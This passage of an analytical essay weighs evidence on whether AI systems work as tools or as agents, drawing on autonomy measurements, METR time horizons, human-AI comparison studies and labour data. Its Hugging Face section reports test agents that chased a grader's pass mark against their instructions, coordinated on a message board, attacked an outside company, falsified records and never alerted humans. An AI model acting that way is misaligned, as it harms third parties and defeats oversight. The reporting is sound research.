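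Among the customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made all these classifications, and the researchers found that it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sizes of these two errors are unknown, so the true share of actions with a person involved could be higher or lower than 73%.

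Claude also rated the autonomy of each action from 1 to 10. Automatic checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 on average, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6. Agents that booked restaurants scored 3 or 4. The ratings reflect how little instruction an agent was following, which can be very little even when the task is simple. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a system can replace a skilled worker.

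Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, because checking an answer there can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This average doesn't separate time spent directing the agent from time spent waiting for it.

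### METR's time horizon

Anthropic argues that people give its models less independence than the models can handle. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

METR's figure is called a time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks without help. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

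*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 0.5. Suppose that *h* is 16 hours and, to keep the numbers simple, *β* is 1. The model then completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. An employer who needs a job done reliably would care more about the four hours than the 16.

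METR's latest usable estimate of a model's time horizon is "at least" 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this estimate, along with METR's statement that it is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. METR considers longer estimates unreliable because its current set contains too few tasks of that length. It published a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider it robust.

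Anthropic's statement that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours is easy to misread, because the hours measure how long the task would take a person. A model might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for two days and fail. For the same reason, the gap between the five-hour and 42-minute figures doesn't directly measure how much independence goes unused. METR's tests also have no real consequences and nobody who can interrupt, while Claude Code stops to ask questions.

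A time horizon measures ability, which a calculator can have without being an agent. Most of METR's tasks require a series of choices, so a model with a long horizon can probably plan and correct itself to some extent. But METR supplies the goal and records only whether the model reaches it. Unlike the block-building tests by Everitt and colleagues, the horizon doesn't measure how fully the model used its ability. It is more useful as a rough guide to *A*, since no person helps the model. It doesn't measure *HA*, what a person and the model would achieve together.

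### How much AI research the models lead

AI companies also measure how much of the work of building new models their current models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the work reached a level Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise Claude. It does not mean that Claude chose the research programme.

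Anthropic discloses that its own models made these ratings. A model could overrate Claude's part in a project, for instance because the records contain pages of Claude's output and only a few lines from the researcher who had the idea. Using the same method in February and August would produce this error in both months, so the increase is probably more reliable than the level in either month, unless the rating model or the way staff keep records changed in between.

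In its review of an earlier assessment of this kind, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, among other things, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The September measure is designed to detect partial automation, but it is still a company's assessment of its own product.

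In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed a person to intervene.

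The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed, including any that failed because nobody intervened. It also doesn't show how much each intervention contributed, because a one-line hint counts the same as an afternoon of repairs. Still, if 55 of 100 successful tasks needed help and nobody could tell in advance which ones, someone had to be available for all 100.

The two companies' figures can't be compared because Anthropic's is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is a share of successes within one range of task lengths. Both figures describe a person working with AI and fit the tool-user claim for the researchers who remain. Neither company reported how many researchers it would have hired without the models.

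### One engineer and about 50 workflows

A single project can show how people and AI divide work more clearly than a percentage can. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner published an account of rewriting Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. He described one engineer supervising about 50 AI workflows running in parallel. The account is not independent, because Anthropic had bought Bun in late 2025.

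The ratio limits what the engineer can have done personally. In an eight-hour day, 50 workflows get an average of 480/50 = 9.6 minutes of attention each. That leaves room for some parts of the job and not others:

- **Setting the goal.** People decided that Bun should move to Rust. This takes very little time compared with the work itself, and the time doesn't grow with the number of workflows.
- **Dividing the work.** One person can decide which parts of the program each workflow should handle, but can't choose every step in 50 of them at once. Most of the smaller choices must have fallen to the models.
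- **Finding errors.** Nobody can read all the code that 50 workflows produce. Automatic checks have to catch most mistakes, and the engineer can then concentrate on the ones that the workflows fail to resolve.
- **Accepting the result.** A person can still decide whether to release the new version, though that decision rests mainly on what the automatic checks report.

If a tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, the engineer was using the workflows as a tool. The workflows can also reasonably be called agents, because they made choices that a team of programmers would otherwise have made. Having an assigned goal is compatible with both descriptions. "One person with a tool" describes the engineer accurately but leaves out the colleagues who would otherwise have been involved. The case resembles the insurance company where one worker with AI does the work of ten.

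As with the repair of the shop's discount codes, the workflows displaced programmers only if the company would otherwise have paid programmers to do the job. It might not have, because rewriting a large program in another language is expensive and adds few features that customers notice.

A port is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Developers deciding what a new product should do have no such check. People are also more likely to publish accounts of projects that worked, and nobody knows how many similar attempts were abandoned without publicity. The case shows that one engineer can supervise this much work of this kind, but not how often that succeeds or what the workflows would have produced without an engineer.

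### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did a great deal of work that nobody had asked for. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff of METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI.

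OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It intended each to work alone and without internet access.

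Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of them, the specified weakness cannot be used to retrieve the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, one found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

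The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents then spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, as agents searched for information about how the grader worked.

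The assumption was wrong. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the flag on the first day and passed. OpenAI reports that the whole effort did not improve the score.

### How the agents divided the work

No person or software assigned the agents roles. The agent that started the board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to an agent that had just joined with the same task and far more budget left. This second agent split the problem into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose instructions traced back to the second agent.

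The agents also developed rules for sharing files. One agent would "own" a file, and others could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop a change. When one file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and, hearing none, went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI says that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

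Several agents with little budget left agreed, when others asked, to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might produce useful information for the rest. In their reasoning, they described this as helping the group.

Agents also recognised limits but did not observe them consistently. One asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation. Yet over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined the attack, although they often stated in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

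### What METR concluded about motive

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the grader worked, and less at stealing answers. To examine the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI system label those that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
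|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or access for later use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also says that the most common reason was learning how to trick or tamper with the grader.

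The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They had about 1,300 records of agent activity, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although all the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests.

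The labels also describe the agents' written reasons, which may differ from the causes of what they did. The agents' behaviour offers some independent support for those reasons. Attempts to trick the grader made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began early on 11 July. The agent that coordinated much of this work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after the search there did not find what it was looking for.

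### New goals or an assigned score

On one reading, the agents formed goals of their own. They built up resources that no single task required, took orders from each other, and sacrificed their own results for the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns that contributed to the incident, and reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task.

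On the other reading, the agents pursued the score that the test offered, and the test had no proper boundaries. The strongest evidence for this is that the 198 tasks OpenAI's models had never solved were only 22% of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents seeking access or influence for its own sake would have had less reason to concentrate on tasks they couldn't solve honestly. The evidence is imperfect, because an agent with a solvable task might have finished before it found the board.

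The instructions told the agents to use one specified weakness and nothing else. An agent that followed them would have stopped or reported that the task was impossible. These agents pursued a passing mark instead, and that aim most likely came from training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test's surroundings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then rewarded them. People "assigned" the score in the sense that they built a process that rewarded it, but no user asked for it, and it conflicted with the user's instructions.

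The poor boundaries are a better explanation of how far the agents got than of what they were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were.

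For most of what happened, the evidence favours the second reading, in which the agents chose many new subgoals to reach a passing mark. The sacrifices fit this reading least well, since an agent that ends its own run can't raise its own score. But they may also have come from training. OpenAI trains models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that. Many of the agents that gave up their runs had also concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose by stopping.

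Researchers could separate the readings better by running the agents again, either with a clear way to report an impossible task or with a notice at the start that the grader checks only the flag. If the attack disappeared, the agents had probably been pursuing the score. If they went on gathering access and helping each other after they had passed, they would be pursuing something else. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had shut down the main model and restricted access to it after the incident.

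The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on nearly identical models and read the same board, and most joined within hours of one agent's discovery. Because their decisions were not independent, the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 700, and is weaker evidence than the number of agents makes it seem. It shows that such behaviour is possible, but nobody can use it to calculate how often agents in ordinary use will do anything similar.

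This is an odd case of competition with people. The agents planned, delegated and persisted for days, which is more than the tool-user claim usually allows for, but they produced nothing that OpenAI wanted. A person who knew how the grader worked could have helped most, by telling them on the first evening that there was nothing to find out.

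## Comparisons of people alone, people with AI and AI alone

The Hugging Face incident is only one case, so it can't show how often people improve on what AI produces. To measure that, researchers have to set the same tasks for people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Many experiments don't test AI alone, so they can show whether people do better with AI, but not whether they improve on what it would have produced without them.

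### Chess

Chess engines are programs that search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried a new form of the game in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, each consulted an engine as they played. They drew the match 3–3. "Freestyle" tournaments later let people enter with any combination of players and engines. Eight large ones took place between 2005 and 2008. An American amateur team, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first, surprising those who had expected a grandmaster to win.

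*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from 2013, gives only qualified support to the common claim that this period proved a person with an engine beats an engine alone. It used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to judge 850 performances in the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when the ranking counted how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than half of the top places when it counted the size of their mistakes. The comparison was not quite fair to the freestyle players, however, because many of the best engine performances came from matches with much more thinking time.

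Their advantage did not last. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, found it hard to see any major benefit from adding a person. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament, and the best team that included a human came third. Kasparov said that same year that a suitable operator with an engine could still beat the top machines, and one tournament is not enough to prove him wrong.

Correspondence chess gives people their best chance of improving on an engine's play, because players have days for each move. The international federation lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, he reached a position from a well-known opening book. The book and the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn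 but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

He doubts that this still works against engines based on neural networks. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, while Edwards won his with only two more. One of those wins came from a clerical error and the other from an opponent leaving the tournament, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* In his most important game, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to force his opponent to push a particular pawn. The plan extended further ahead than the engines could search, but the game still ended in a draw after 119 moves.

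Since then, wins have almost disappeared. A post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counts 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, and 136 draws and one win in a 2024 qualifying event. The writer concludes that people no longer matter in high-level play with engines. The counts don't quite prove this, because both sides in these games had a person as well as an engine. They show that players almost never added enough to beat each other, as we would expect if there were almost no room left for improvement, like in noughts and crosses. A commenter in the discussion about correspondence chess proposed a direct test, in which 100 players with engines would each play the top engines alone, with a limit on computing time. Until someone runs it, the best-supported conclusion is that a person adds very little at the top level, and possibly nothing.

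Engines caught up with these pairs without becoming more like agents in most of the senses philosophers use. Engines still receive a position, compare the possible moves and display one, as they did in 2005. They have gained no autonomy or efficacy in Dung's sense. Butlin's criterion is an exception, because newer engines such as Leela learned by playing against themselves, the kind of learning he requires of an agent. But people were already losing their advantage by 2013, several years before Leela existed, so a tool can make its user unnecessary just by getting better at its job.

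### How a person can help a weak system and harm a strong one

Suppose an AI system answers correctly with probability *a*, and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. The pair is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first part of the formula covers right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers wrong answers that the person corrects. The pair does better than the AI if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the spoiled answers, *af*. This happens when

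*a* < *c*/(*c* + *f*).

In a made-up example, a doctor corrects 40% of a system's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The doctor's changes lower overall accuracy if the system's own accuracy is above the limit of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. The table shows the results for 1,000 X-rays.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Errors by the AI | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers the doctor spoils | Accuracy of the pair |
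|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 0.84 |
| 0.89 | 110 | 44 | 45 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 0.92 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but the best system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To improve on a system that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as to change a right one. If the system is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely.

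In practice, *c* and *f* may change as *a* rises. A doctor who learns to trust the better system might overrule it less often, and *f* might fall to 0.01. If *c* stayed at 0.4, the pair would then score 0.96 and beat the system's 0.95. But a better system's remaining errors are probably the difficult ones, which the doctor is also likely to miss. If *c* fell to 0.1 as well, the pair would score slightly less than the system alone. Predicting the pair's score therefore requires measuring how reviewers respond to the system's answers, as well as how accurate the system is.

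The formula also leaves out cost. At an accuracy of 0.80, the doctor adds 40 right answers per 1,000. That would be well worth paying for if each one prevented a missed cancer, but not for a low-stakes task such as sorting photographs.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone.

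The marketing site Martech Zone reports an average difference of −0.23, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Its article also wrongly says that combinations did worse than "either working alone". A pair can do better than the person but worse than the AI, like the doctor with the 95% system if she would score 0.85 by herself. This analysis would count such a pair against combining the two, even though the AI helped her a great deal.

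Comparing a person working with AI to the better of the person alone and the AI alone is still the right way to test the tool-user claim. Langlotz's statement that a human plus a machine is better than either alone did not hold on average in these experiments.

Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people were already better than the AI. The formula suggests this is because someone who is better than the system at a task can usually recognise its errors. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, makes the reverse point that poor performers make poor supervisors. His example is detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone did worse. Giving those people the final decision lowered accuracy.

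Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions. This may be because someone writing a report with AI can take over the parts they do well, while someone reviewing an AI's diagnosis can only accept or reject it.

These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all of them used systems much weaker than today's. There is no simple way to update the average using the formula, because better AI makes it harder for a person to add anything to a decision but may also be easier to work with.

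### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people change other people's minds. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

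The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

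| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of these leads are statistically significant. The coaching may have made no difference, because the debaters' improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

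The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply had 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

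In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because giving a few pence to charity barely goes against a person's interests.

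The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign that wanted lasting results would probably have to repeat the conversations, and an AI could do that much more cheaply than a team of canvassers.

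The experiments compare *A* with *H*. No group of people had live AI help. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. The coached debaters had learned from the AI, but they wrote every message themselves.

A debater who approved the AI's messages before sending them would probably slow it down. At 250 words a minute, reading a 294-word reply takes about 70 seconds. The researchers limited the AI's length and speed together, so the effect of delay alone is unclear. A longer message might keep most of its effect even if it arrived a minute later. The debater could also make the conversation more honest by removing false claims. But if the only measure is how far opinions move, removing those claims would probably lower the pair's score and make the pair seem worse than the AI alone.

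### Programmers with and without AI

METR compared programmers with and without AI, but did not test AI alone. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In a later update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. For these developers, *HA* was lower than *H*, at least in speed, contrary to the slogan that whoever has the newer tool will win.

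METR started a second experiment in August 2025, using better tools and recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took about 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took about 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

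The experiment had become difficult to run because developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The remaining tasks were therefore ones where AI helped less. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

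*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go substantially faster with AI. The developer who gained most was 25% faster, but with 57 developers and noisy measurements, the largest gain would be partly due to luck. The 12% figure is more informative because it suggests that developers could predict to some extent where AI would help. If so, they would gain more in ordinary work, where they choose when to use AI, than in an experiment where the choice is made for them.

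Developers' reluctance to give up AI is evidence that they value it, but METR's earlier study found that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be unreliable. AI may also make work less tiring without making it faster. Neither experiment measured what the agents could have done without a developer, which an employer would also want to know.

### Freelance projects

AI alone does much worse on commissioned work than it does in chess or persuasion. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The index contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and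 files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the leading score is now 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) gave a slightly higher early figure of 16.1% for the leader in July. The best result has risen quickly, from 6 to 38 of the 240 projects, but the leading agent still fails on 202. These scores don't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models.

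Better software around the models also contributed. The agents now work in pairs. One does the project and the other reviews it as a demanding client would, until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. The reviewing agent does some of the checking that a person used to do for a chatbot.

The Center for AI Safety also tried, unsuccessfully, to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. One project shows how this can happen. The brief asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to detect this, and AI systems are still poor at using 3D programs.

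Checking is therefore still valuable on these projects, and it adds to the cost. If Fable 5 spent its maximum budget of $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost $150/0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average professional charged. The true figure is lower because many projects finish under budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 16 acceptable results in every 100.

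The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. This omission probably favours AI, since people are fairly good at asking clients what they want. The index also has no group of professionals using AI, though Grace argued that the fair comparison is with people who have the best tools. A designer who lets Fable 5 make a first draft might beat both the agent and the professional's original work, but the index doesn't test this.

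The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria may be useless to a client and still save an employee several hours. These tests can show that AI alone falls short, but they don't measure how much an employee would add to it.

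### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments to find an answer and write its own paper. The task had no automatic score, and the original authors reviewed the agents' work as they would any submission.

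The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and did all the other engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half the model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's length rules.

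The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. The reviewers told them about many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agents added caveats when they needed to redesign the study. In terms of the formula, finding an error is only part of correcting it. Someone also has to see that the whole approach has failed and decide to start again, and the agents did not do this in either project.

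Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first agent's software was to blame. Two research questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that AI will transform work gradually, so the result fits a view they already held. The researchers have released the reviews, along with the agents' logs for one of the two papers, so others can check the judgement.

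Anonymous review would avoid some of these biases but add others. Kirgis and colleagues note that a company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that a conference accepts. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Kirgis and colleagues compare AI alone with researchers who spent months on the same questions. Their study suggests a division of work in which a researcher chooses the approach, decides when to abandon it and leaves the engineering to agents. People with AI would then do better than AI alone (*HA* > *A*), and probably better than people alone (*HA* > *H*), but the study did not test this division.

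### Why short, scored tasks favour AI alone

Before a task can be scored automatically, someone has to define success, supply the necessary information and find a way to check the answer. People would otherwise do this work as part of the task. The rules of chess settle all of it in advance, so players compete only on choosing good moves. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to do some of this work themselves, and they failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question and whether they had enough of it.

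Developers can also use a score to train models. Reinforcement learning can use millions of attempts at a task if a program can grade them, but two researchers may need days to grade a single paper. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model trains. Progress on such measures may therefore be much faster than progress on work that is hard to grade.

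Experiments with short tasks also give people little time to learn where a system makes mistakes. The amateurs who won the first freestyle tournament were experts in chess software. In the discussion of correspondence chess, a former highly ranked player described running several engines at once and knowing the weaknesses of each. Someone who uses a system for the first time in an experiment lacks this knowledge, so their *c* is likely to be lower and their *f* higher than after a year of working with it.

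A long job magnifies the effect of a human reviewer, whether that effect is good or bad. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the AI gets each step right with probability 0.95. The AI alone completes the job with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and never spoils a right answer raises the probability to 0.54, although the same reviewer would improve a one-step job only from 0.95 to 0.97. If the reviewer also spoils 5% of the right answers, the probability of completing the 20-step job falls to 0.20.

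Real jobs leave more room for error than this, because people and agents can go back and fix mistakes they notice later. The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason not to put too much weight on length, since agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. On the software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, agents were less successful on longer tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

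A company deciding whether to keep its reviewers would have to measure both *c* and *f* on its own work. Measuring *f* is harder, because a corrected error usually leaves a record, while a right answer that a reviewer changed may look like another correction.

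## Labour-market evidence on who displaces whom

Tests on set tasks can show whether a person improves on an AI system, but not how employers respond. If the user has to be another worker in the same job, the tool-user claim predicts that workers who adopt AI will gain employment at the expense of similar workers who don't. The agency reply predicts that both groups will lose work, because the employer's system does the job whether or not the worker can use one.

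Suppose an industry employs 200 accountants, and half of them use AI. Without AI, 90 of every 100 would still have their jobs two years later. The table gives made-up results for each prediction.

| | Users still employed | Non-users still employed | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-user claim | 95 | 45 | 50 | 140 |
| Agency reply | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| AI has no effect | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

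The total is the same under the tool-user claim and the agency reply, so researchers can't tell from the total alone which is right. They also need the difference between users and non-users, but with that figure alone they couldn't distinguish the agency reply from no effect at all. Most studies measure only one of the two.

### Why exposure scores cannot settle the question

Most employment studies start from an exposure score, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that researchers then check whether employment has fallen in occupations with high scores. An accountant who has never opened a chatbot gets the same score as a colleague who uses one all day, so these studies measure something like the total in the table.

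The score is also a poor guide to who uses AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers and found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. A high score does not always go with job losses either. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that more exposed occupations had faster employment growth from 2005 to 2023, but that the pattern reversed among occupations that involve influencing and assisting people.

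### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

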